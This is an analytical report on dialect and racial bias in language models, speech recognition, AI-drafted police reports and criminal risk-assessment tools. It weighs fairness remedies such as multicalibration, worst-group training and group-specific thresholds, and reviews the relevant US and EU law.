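*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 tweet pairs to test three models released in 2024. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When they rated tweets one at a time, the standard version got better scores on nearly every trait, but most differences were small to moderate. The differences generally grew when the prompt showed both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by 52%.

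A judge usually sentences one defendant at a time, so the smaller gaps are probably the better guide to sentencing. The larger gaps would be more relevant if someone asked a model which of two witnesses was more credible.

Newer results also suggest that making race explicit does not reliably reduce the prejudice models show. In side-by-side comparisons, Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect made the bias worse in two of the three models. *Aligning to What?* (2025), which used matched guises to study the limits of human-feedback training, found unfavourable associations with African Americans in all its models even when the prompt stated race.

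These studies show that dialect bias persisted in models from 2024. They don't show whether it has shrunk, because trait ratings can't be compared directly with the verdicts in Hofmann and colleagues' experiments. No published study appears to have repeated the verdict and sentencing experiments on models from 2025 or 2026, or tested how dialect affects bail decisions or predictions of reoffending.

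Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two 2025 models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete sentences taken from Wikipedia. When the instruction was written in African American English, the completions were slightly closer to the original text but also more negative, especially on politics and religion. The researchers drafted the dialect instruction with a language model's help, so it may not represent how people really write.

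Future tests also need a way to judge whether an effect is large. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) measures the effect of dialect on the same scale as the effect of harmless changes, such as rewording a case or reordering the options. If harmless changes alter many decisions, the model is too erratic to use on anyone. But even a dialect effect no larger than the effect of these changes could do more harm to one group, because it consistently shifts decisions in the same direction, while harmless changes can shift them either way.

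### Why a rare dialect is learned poorly

African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open collections of training text, according to research cited in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026). Common quality filters also remove text in African American English more often than text in mainstream American English.

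According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), each training example slightly adjusts a language model, so the expected adjustment from a pattern is proportional to how often it occurs. Later training on common patterns often overwrites what the model learned from rare ones. Similarly, a small group has little weight in a risk tool's total error because it contributes few cases. In one benchmark, language models often failed reasoning problems in African American English that they reliably solved in standard English.

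### Speech recognition since 2020

The usual measure of transcription errors is

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

Word error rate counts every word error equally, however much it changes the meaning. If a suspect says "I ain't touched him" and the transcript reads "I touched him", a denial has become a confession. One word of four is missing, so the error rate is 25%, the same as if the software had dropped an "um" from a four-word sentence.

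In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The systems made an average of 35 errors per hundred words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). For Black men, the figure was over 40. Over 20% of the Black speakers' samples and fewer than 2% of the white speakers' had at least half the words wrong, which made the transcripts practically useless, according to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*.

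The gap was equally large for identical phrases, which suggests that the systems had more trouble with pronunciation than with vocabulary or grammar. But the two groups' recordings came from separate collections, so differences in recording quality may explain part of the gap, even for identical phrases.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine openly available models on Fair-Speech, a collection of about 26,000 recordings in which people from seven ethnic groups read prompted sentences. Six of the nine show the range of results:

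| Model | Word error rate, white speakers | Word error rate, Black speakers | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wav2Vec2-large | 26.3% | 41.6% | 1.6 |
| Whisper-small | 10.5% | 18.6% | 1.8 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 1.1 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 7.6% | 12.1% | 1.6 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 4.9% | 11.7% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 3.0 |

Black speakers had the highest error rate of any group in all nine models. As with face recognition, the trend depends on the measure. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B made the fewest errors for Black speakers but had the table's largest ratio of Black to white error rates, because it made so few errors for white speakers. Whisper-large-v3 had almost no gap between Black and white speakers, but it did badly on Indian accents in another dataset. About half of its errors there were added words, including phrases it repeated over and over and some nobody had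 said.

Mojarad and Tang tested five transcription models on 10,036 stretches of speech from interviews with 223 African American speakers. They examined two dialect features. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", raised the error rate across the whole utterance. Shortening a word such as "test" to "tes'" mainly affected the transcription of that word. Larger or better-trained models made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature. Tests in which people read from a prompt may understate the errors in natural speech, because they cover a dialect's pronunciation but not its grammar.

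Evidence on other accents also gives little reason to expect the problem to disappear on its own. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, mostly on the accents of people who speak English as a second language. The gap with standard accents narrowed significantly in only two of eight datasets. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' technical reports considered accent diversity at all.

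A speech model's overall error rate can improve while its results for Black speakers get worse. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) removed layers from a speech model to make it more efficient, retraining a connecting part each time. After they removed the first two layers, the overall error rate fell from 21.6% to 21.1%, but the rate for Black speakers rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. Black speakers had made 30% of the recordings, so they weren't a small group in this test. The overall rate still fell because results improved for other groups, especially Native Americans.

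### From a body camera to a police report

Police already use speech transcription and language models together to write reports. Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, produces a first draft from audio of an encounter. *Cops are using AI to write reports* (Murphy and O'Brien, 2024) describes its use in Oklahoma City. Police in East Palo Alto, California, have also used it.

A draft takes shape in several steps:

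1. The camera records the encounter. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) notes that it often captures the officer more clearly than civilians, and that sirens and overlapping voices make transcription harder.
2. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript.
3. A language model turns the transcript into a narrative. Axon names OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as the underlying model and says it adjusted the model to prevent speculation.
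4. The officer edits the draft, fills in missing details and signs off on its accuracy.

A garbled line looks wrong in a transcript, but a language model may turn it into a fluent sentence, which makes the error harder to notice. The ACLU (2024) warns that transcription errors may compound language models' own errors. According to the digital rights group EFF, the software uses only the audio, so it can't detect someone shaking their head in the video.

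The language model could also add bias from skewed training data to the hidden errors on small groups, for example by describing a person as more aggressive than they were because of their dialect. Research that Haq and Saldías cite found that language models often distort the sentiment of text in African American English. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens in police drafts.

The main check on a draft is the officer, who was present and can replay the recording. Drafts also contain placeholders that the officer must deal with. A sample published by Axon has one for why a driver got a warning instead of a ticket. Placeholders draw attention to missing information, but not to plausible sentences that are wrong.

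Even a careful review can leave the racial gap in place. Suppose a Black and a white civilian each say 200 words, and the software has the error rates of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. The transcripts would contain about 17 and 6 errors. If officers corrected 90% of the errors in each transcript, about 1.7 and 0.6 would remain, so the Black civilian's transcript would still have about three times as many. The gap would widen if officers also misunderstood the Black civilian's dialect more often.

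A supervisor may not know which reports need closer checking. In a study described by the ACLU, 92 senior officers judged 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with the AI tool Draft One, and did no better than chance at identifying the AI-drafted ones. This doesn't show that those reports were less accurate, since a good draft would also be hard to spot.

The closest laboratory evidence comes from a study by Wang, Cusick and colleagues (2024), most of them Axon employees. *FairLENS* tested 12 speech recognition systems on police scenarios performed by more than 2,300 volunteers. In recordings of single speakers, made mostly on phones, the systems tended to do worse for African American and Asian speakers, teenagers and people with Southern accents. In scripted conversations recorded on body cameras, outdoor noise raised the error rate more for some groups, including pairs of Asian or Hispanic speakers.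 Most of the systems dated from 2021 or 2022, and people reading scripts don't speak as they would in a real arrest.

No published field study appears to have measured whether transcripts of real police encounters contain more errors when the speaker is Black, or how many of those errors remain in signed reports. Field research so far has focused on other questions. A study led by Ian Adams found that Draft One saved no time at one agency, and KQED reported that his team was still investigating whether it improved accuracy. According to Police Magazine, Axon's study had 24 experts compare the quality of reports written with and without Draft One.

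To fill the gap, researchers would need to compare recordings, transcripts, first drafts and signed reports from the same encounters. EFF says that Axon's design of Draft One leaves police chiefs and independent researchers no meaningful way to audit its use. Without such a comparison, a misheard sentence could help support a charge, which could later count as criminal history in a risk assessment tool.

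## What corrects each fault and at what cost

Developers fix errors on a small group by changing how a model uses its records, but if the records are skewed, they have to change what the records measure. The wrong repair can improve a tool's test results while making it treat people worse. Some repairs also require knowing a person's race, which US law restricts.

### More cases and separate recalibration

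Adding cases reduces the error that comes from having too few members of a group in the training data, but collecting them can take years. A county that releases 40 members of a small group each year needs 20 years to reach 800, and by then its population and policing will have changed. Borrowing cases from other counties is faster, but the same conduct may lead to arrest more or less often there, as in Memphis and Nashville.

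Separate recalibration needs fewer cases because it keeps the tool's formula and changes only the probability assigned to each score. If members of a small group with predicted chances of rearrest of 20%, 40% and 60% are rearrested at rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, the developer replaces the predictions for that group with the observed rates. This works well when a tool ranks a group's members correctly but predicts too high or too low a risk for most of them, as PATTERN does with Asian men.

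Recalibration can't fix poor ranking. In the earlier example of a minority of fifty people, 5 of the 25 the tool flagged had a new arrest, and so did 5 of the 25 it didn't flag. Recalibration would give all fifty a score of 20%, which matches the group's arrest rate but doesn't help a judge see who is riskier.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) proves a general version of this for pretrial tools. A tool's likelihood ratio is how many times more often it flags people with the outcome than people without it. Recalibration that keeps people in the same order can't improve this ratio. Suppose 5% of released people commit a violent offence and the tool flags them three times as often as everyone else. Then only about 14% of the people it flags will commit one. Recalibration can replace a misleading "high risk" label with the accurate 14% figure, but the tool needs better features to raise that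 figure.

If the labels are skewed, recalibration can also move scores in the wrong direction. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) found that among defendants whom COMPAS rated low risk, Black defendants had new arrests sooner and more often than white defendants. The difference persisted in a test that accounted for people's exact scores, though the evidence was weaker. Recalibrating scores separately for each race would therefore raise some Black defendants' scores. If police are more likely to catch Black people for the same conduct, this could improve the tool's predictions of arrest but worsen its predictions of offending.

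### Multicalibration

Recalibrating by race alone can miss errors on a group defined by several traits. Suppose a tool gives 400 people a 40% chance of a new arrest, with 100 in each of four groups, and the true chances are:

| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 30% | 50% |
| White | 50% | 30% |

As in the earlier example of fairness gerrymandering, the predictions look accurate when checked by race alone or sex alone, but they are ten points too low for Black women and white men and ten points too high for Black men and white women.

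Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a remedy called multicalibration. The developer lists a collection of groups, which may overlap. For every group S in the collection and every score v, the predictions must satisfy

|v − average true chance among members of S with score v| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance, such as two percentage points. The algorithm looks for a group and a score that break this rule, shifts those people's predictions toward the correct average, and repeats until it finds no more violations. In the example, it would correct all four groups, and the average squared error would fall from 0.24 to 0.23. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a developer can apply the method to any existing model without increasing its squared error.

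The groups still have to be large enough. In the simplest version of the proof, the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but halving the smallest group's share of the population multiplies the number of cases needed by 64. The researchers improve on this bound, but it shows why thousands of overlapping groups may be easier to handle than one tiny group.

Multicalibration does not equalise error rates, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this with a weather example. A forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B, so both forecasts are right. The mayor of A could still complain that her city's sunny days were given a higher chance of rain than B's, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny.

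As its inventors say, multicalibration addresses bias that enters during training but not bias already in the data. If arrest records overstate one group's offending, a multicalibrated tool will reproduce the overstatement for every subgroup.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) tests a related but weaker correction on COMPAS. The method uses 1,000 of 6,787 records to remove the average error for overlapping groups by race and sex, and it needed almost no extra adjustment to guarantee this result. But the researchers made the uncorrected predictions by dividing the COMPAS score by ten, so that a score of 7 became a 70% chance. Some of the error they removed may have come from this crude conversion.

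### Training for the worst-served group

Instead of minimising the average error, a developer can minimise the error of whichever group has the highest. Suppose 95% of people belong to a majority and 5% to a minority, and there are two possible models:

| | Majority's error | Minority's error | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 20% | 40% | 21.0% |
| Model 2 | 22% | 30% | 22.4% |

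Ordinary training chooses model 1, and training for the worst-served group chooses model 2.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested this approach on two image tasks and one language task. In one image task, a network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training photographs appeared against water, so the network did badly on the few that appeared against land. At first the method often made little difference, because a large network can memorise its training data. Its training error is then close to zero for every group, so there is no group with high training error for the method to focus on.

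The researchers then added regularisation, which limits how closely the network can fit the training data. With strong regularisation, the method reached 85% accuracy on the worst-served group in the bird task, compared with 21% for ordinary training with the same regularisation. Across the three tasks, the method raised the worst group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, usually with a small loss in average accuracy. These gains may not extend to risk tools, because most are too simple to memorise their data.

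*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) presents a similar method that suits simpler models, such as linear regression. The algorithm repeatedly fits a model and increases the weight of the groups with the largest errors. In some of the paper's tests, this gave better results than forcing all groups to have equal errors.

Equalising errors can mean making more mistakes on the groups that are easier to predict, without helping anyone else. In the table above, a developer could equalise model 2's errors by raising the majority's error rate from 22% to 30%. Diana and colleagues' proposed method needs people's race only during training, not when the finished tool scores someone.

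### Changing the weights, the label or the features

All of these methods treat the recorded outcome as the truth, so they can't repair skewed records. Giving some cases more weight usually fails for the same reason. In the two-neighbourhood example, 200 of 1,000 people offended in each, but police recorded 100 new arrests in the mostly Black neighbourhood and 50 in the mostly white one. If a developer counts every case from the white neighbourhood three times, the file contains 150 arrests among 3,000 people, which is still a rate of 5%.

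The right weight for each arrest is one divided by the chance that an offence in that neighbourhood leads to arrest. With 100 arrests at a chance of 0.5 and 50 arrests at a chance of 0.25, this gives 200 offenders in each neighbourhood. But police files don't contain these chances. The correction for place-based prediction used weights of this kind, which was possible because departments know where they send patrols.

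A better label avoids the need for such weights, as when the health care researchers predicted illness instead of cost. In criminal justice, the usual proposal is to predict violent arrests instead of all arrests. Berk and Elzarka (2019), in *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, report what happened to 300,000 people after their first court appearance in a large US metropolitan area:

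| After release | White people | Black people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No new arrest | 58% | 56% |
| Arrest for a non-violent crime | 35% | 32% |
| Arrest for a violent crime | 7% | 11% |

Overall arrest rates were almost the same for both groups, but Black people were more than 1.5 times as likely to have a new arrest for a violent crime. Switching to violent arrests as the less skewed label would therefore probably widen the racial gap in this area's scores. The switch could still be right, because a better label is meant to measure the right outcome, whether or not the gap shrinks. Violent arrests are rare, but this matters less in an area this large, where about 30,000 people had one, than in a county with 2,000 releases, which might have only 200.

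Berk and Elzarka propose training the tool only on white people and then using it for everyone. This removes any racial skew in the labels, because the tool never learns from Black people's later arrests. But it leaves the skew in the features. In an earlier example, two people had each committed 20 offences. One had six arrests because police caught 30% of offences in that neighbourhood, and the other had two because police caught 10%. If the tool learned only from people like the second, it would treat six arrests as a sign of 60 offences. Berk and Elzarka make further adjustments because the two groups' features differ. They present the result as a compromise that enough people might accept, not as perfectly fair.

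Dropping a feature helps if it predicts arrests and offending in opposite directions, as the kitchen-sink theorem shows. But it can remove information that separates low-risk from high-risk people in the same group. For example, a lender that looks only at an applicant's neighbourhood can't tell low-risk from high-risk applicants who live there.

### Different thresholds for different groups

Another approach keeps the scores but changes the threshold for each group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defined two targets. "Equalized odds" requires groups to have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. "Equal opportunity" requires only that people who merit the favourable outcome, such as borrowers who would repay a loan, receive it at the same rate in each group. For a tool that decides whom to detain, the closest equivalent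 is an equal false positive rate.

Sometimes no threshold gives exactly the right rate, but flagging some people by lottery can. In the earlier example with three risk bands, the court could match group A's false positive rate only by flagging 175 of group B's 400 high-risk members. If it chose them by lottery, each of the 400 would have a 44% chance of being flagged, while everyone in group A with the same risk would be flagged.

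With separate thresholds for each group, people with equal risk can be treated differently. Hardt and colleagues argue that the change can still be worthwhile because it shifts the burden of uncertain predictions from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who then has a reason to collect better data.

The method also relies on the recorded outcome. Suppose 30% of the people in each of two groups of 1,000 offend, and police arrest half of the offenders in the first group and 30% in the second. The 850 people without an arrest in the first group include 150 offenders, or 18%. The 910 in the second include 210, or 23%. Equalizing false positive rates would therefore mean comparing two sets of people whose conduct differed.

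Separate thresholds may reduce accuracy only slightly when a tool offers help. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) describes work with Johnson County, Kansas, to choose 500 people for mental health outreach, using models that predicted who would be booked into jail within a year. Without adjustment, the models found a 40% to 100% larger share of the white people who would be booked than of the Black people. Separate thresholds nearly equalized these shares. In an initial test of many models, which compared white and non-white people, the share of correct selections fell by an average of only 0.06 percentage points.

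This is good evidence that making a program fairer doesn't always reduce its accuracy much. The results were less stable for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the population studied. The program predicted jail bookings, so it could still miss people who needed help but whom police were less likely to arrest.

### What equal error rates cost in Broward County

Detention is a harder case because a mistake can take away one person's liberty or expose another to violence. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) used ProPublica's data on 3,377 Black and white defendants to estimate the trade-offs of several fairness rules. They trained their own model, without race as an input, to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. Its AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.73 for COMPAS.

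They assumed that the court would detain 30% of defendants and looked for the thresholds that would prevent as much violent crime as possible under each rule. They repeated the test on 100 random splits of the data and compared the results with those from a single threshold for everyone.

| Rule | Increase in violent crime | Share of detainees who are low risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
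| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

"Low risk" here means the person would go free under the single threshold. For every 100 violent crimes that released defendants would commit under that threshold, they would commit about 107 under equal false positive rates. The court would also detain some lower-risk people in place of higher-risk ones.

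The single threshold would detain Black defendants at more than twice the rate of white defendants (40% versus 18%). The same is true among people with no new violent arrest (32% versus 14%).

Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest that a county could reduce harm without separate thresholds by improving its predictions, raising the threshold for everyone, or supervising risky people in the community instead of jailing them. They also acknowledge that heavier policing could lead a tool to underestimate white defendants' risk, but they consider this less of a problem for serious crimes.

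### Is rearrest the right yardstick?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai object that these estimates count arrests, while the public cares about crimes. Suppose a court can detain only one of two people. The first has a 15% chance of arrest and belongs to a group in which police catch half of offenders. The second has a 12% chance of arrest and belongs to a group in which police catch 30%. Their chances of offending are therefore 30% and 40%, so detaining the second person prevents more crime, even though it looks like a mistake by three percentage points when judged by arrests.

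The objection is sound, but its strength depends on which arrests are counted. Corbett-Davies and colleagues counted only arrests for violent crimes, and the incident reports from 16 states showed no sign that police generally catch a larger share of Black violent offenders. The objection is stronger against tools that predict arrests of any kind, especially where drug arrests are common.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also estimate that Black people receive risk scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people, and conclude that race causes the difference. They say the comparison controls for criminal history, socioeconomic status and location. But their appendix lists no variables for prior arrests, convictions, current charges, income or home address. It does list age, sex, marital status, language, and legal and custody status.

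The analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward provides too little evidence to support a conclusion about what causes the racial gap. Black defendants there were more likely to have prior arrests, and COMPAS uses criminal history, so the estimated gap could reflect their records. Unequal policing may have inflated those records, but this analysis can't separate its effect from real differences in conduct. The appendix also lists the recommended supervision level, which probably depends on the risk score itself, so controlling for it could hide part of the gap.

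The article's best-known figures are two disparate impact ratios, 0.48 in the data and 0.37 in a model's predictions. The written definition is confusing, but the counts in the appendix clarify it. The model rated 218 of 621 Black people (35%) and 82 of 623 other people (13%) as high risk. Dividing the second rate by the first gives 0.37. The model therefore rated Black people high risk about 2.7 times as often as others, compared with 2.1 times in the data.

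Cofone and Khern-am-nuai compare these ratios with the "80% rule", a guideline from US employment law that a group's rate of favourable outcomes should be at least 80% of the majority's. But their ratios compare unfavourable outcomes. The same model rated 65% of Black people and 87% of others as low risk, the favourable outcome. The ratio of those rates is 0.75, which still fails the rule, but by much less.

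The two ratios also don't show that COMPAS amplifies bias in arrest data. The article calls ProPublica's file the COMPAS training data, but the file contains scores that COMPAS had already produced. The researchers trained a new model to predict those scores, so the change from 0.48 to 0.37 shows that a simplified imitation of COMPAS had a larger racial gap than COMPAS did.

### What the error counts show

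Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tested how fairness affects prediction errors by adjusting a model until it rated Black people and others low risk at nearly equal rates, then comparing its predictions with new arrests. False negatives almost disappeared and false positives rose, which they interpret as a correction for biased arrests.

Their article uses "positive" to mean high risk in the section on bias amplification but low risk in the conclusion. The base rates fit the second meaning. If "positive" meant a new arrest, 58% of Black people and 71% of others would have been arrested again, which contradicts the other analyses of the Broward data. If it means no new arrest, the arrest rates are 42% and 29%, close to Barenstein's corrected figures. A "false positive" here is therefore someone the model rated low risk who was arrested again.

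| | Black people, usual model | Black people, adjusted model | Others, usual model | Others, adjusted model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 621 | 621 | 623 | 623 |
| Rated high risk | 218 | 14 | 82 | 9 |
| Rated high risk, no new arrest | 63 | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| Rated low risk, new arrest | 107 | 250 | 124 | 171 |

The adjusted model equalises the ratings by labelling 98% of Black people and 99% of others low risk. It misses 95% of the people in each group who are arrested again. Its accuracy is 66%, compared with 74% for the usual model and 65% for a rule that flags nobody.

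These counts don't support the claim that the adjustment corrects for biased policing. If police had inflated Black people's arrest numbers, a correction would lower Black people's scores relative to everyone else's, but it wouldn't be a reason to stop flagging everyone else. The counts also don't show that fairness requires a large sacrifice, because the two models flag very different numbers of people. Corbett-Davies and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the detention rate at 30%.

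A second test, which aimed for equalized odds, gave a more useful result. The adjusted model flagged 219 people instead of 431, and its accuracy fell only from 76.5% to 75.9%. Among people with no new arrest, the share flagged fell from 27% to 8% for Black people and from 10% to 3% for others. But the model missed 261 people who had new arrests, up from 151, and the error rates remained unequal. Much of the benefit probably came from flagging fewer people, which a court could also do by raising the threshold for everyone.

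Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's stronger argument cites research on "model multiplicity". For most prediction problems, several models are about equally accurate but have different racial gaps. If so, a developer can look for the one with the smallest gap before giving up any accuracy. The Kansas project suggests that such gains are possible, though it achieved them with separate thresholds.

### What judges do with the scores

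An agency could also stop using a risk tool. That would leave the decisions to judges, whose choices in New York also showed a racial gap, and could sacrifice real benefits. In a Virginia experiment described by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, researchers randomly chose pretrial agencies to adopt supervision guidelines based on a risk tool. Defendants at those agencies were nearly twice as likely to be released as defendants elsewhere, and those released were less risky on average.

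Keeping a tool doesn't guarantee that judges will follow it. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai summarise a study of sentencing in Virginia by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024). Judges changed their sentences when they first received risk scores, but relied on them less over time. Following the tool strictly would have sharply reduced the chance of incarceration, but it would also have slightly increased reoffending and led to relatively longer sentences for young people.

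Judges departed from the scores partly because many of them treat youth as a reason for leniency. They gave defendants under 23 sentences almost 30% shorter than those of older people with the same risk, even though youth usually raises a risk score. But they also gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those of white defendants with the same score, even after the researchers accounted for the judge and the sentence the guidelines recommended.

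Removing racial bias from the scores would therefore not be enough to make sentences equal. These figures compare only people sentenced after courts started using the tool, so they don't show whether the scores widened or narrowed the gap. Finding out would require a comparison with earlier sentences or with courts that had no scores.

Before Kentucky made pretrial risk assessment mandatory, rural defendants were about eight percentage points more likely to be detained than defendants in cities and suburbs. The gap later closed and then reversed. Rural judges responded more to the new law, while the release rate in cities and suburbs fell from about 70% in January 2010 to 55% in January 2016. This difference helps explain why the change mainly benefited white defendants, since more Black defendants lived in urban counties.

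Because results vary between places, and many of the studies Lawson and colleagues reviewed were weak, an agency should check its own courts. For each case, it can record the score, the recommendation and the judge's decision, then compare how often judges override the tool for each group.

### US law on race and unequal effects

The repairs differ in whether the finished tool needs to know a person's race:

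| Repair | Does it need race to score someone? |
| --- | --- |
| More cases | No |
| Training for the worst-served group | No |
| A better label or fewer features | No |
| Multicalibration | Yes, if race defines any of the groups |
| Separate recalibration by race | Yes |
| Separate thresholds by race | Yes, to decide whom to flag |

US courts apply "strict scrutiny", their most demanding test, when the government classifies people by race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect separate thresholds to trigger it, because a Black defendant could go free while an equally risky white defendant stayed in jail. Separate recalibration would probably face the same challenge. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, which rejected race-conscious college admissions, makes both methods harder to defend.

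Using race to build a tool is less clearly forbidden. The law professor Deborah Hellman, whom Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite, argues that using race to decide which other features an algorithm includes doesn't necessarily break the law. Developers can't rely on her argument as settled law.

Public opinion may also limit what agencies can do. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on which people a risk tool should treat as similar. They concluded that the comparison should consider age and sex but ignore race. They also found that no US statute or regulation had turned the principle of treating similar people alike into a technical test.

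A separate legal doctrine, disparate impact, covers practices that look neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group. In employment, housing and lending, such a practice can be unlawful unless the organisation has a valid business reason for it. The doctrine gives defendants in criminal cases much less protection. Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court has held that unequal effects alone do not violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, so a defendant who challenges a risk score on equal protection grounds must show intentional discrimination.

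Federal enforcement has also weakened. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact rules for organisations that receive its funding, which include many police departments and courts. Neither step repealed the statutes on employment and housing.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai propose two legal duties for companies that sell risk tools to courts. The companies would have to make reasonable efforts to reduce proven racial bias, and to show that their labels and data are adequate. The second duty would be especially useful for skewed records, because a company could no longer defend a tool just by showing that it predicts arrests.

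### Data checks under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the data AI systems use as well as the results they produce. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.

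Other police tools that assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending count as "high-risk". Article 10 of the act requires their developers to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent or reduce them. When strictly necessary, they may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias, subject to safeguards. This permission makes subgroup checks possible in countries where agencies would otherwise avoid using such data.

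Representative data do little to correct skewed labels, because a dataset can be representative of the people police arrested but not of the people who committed crimes. The requirements to limit errors and examine bias could address this fault, but only if regulators compare arrest records with evidence from outside police files.

The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as policing and courts, so agencies should check the amended text before relying on the August date.
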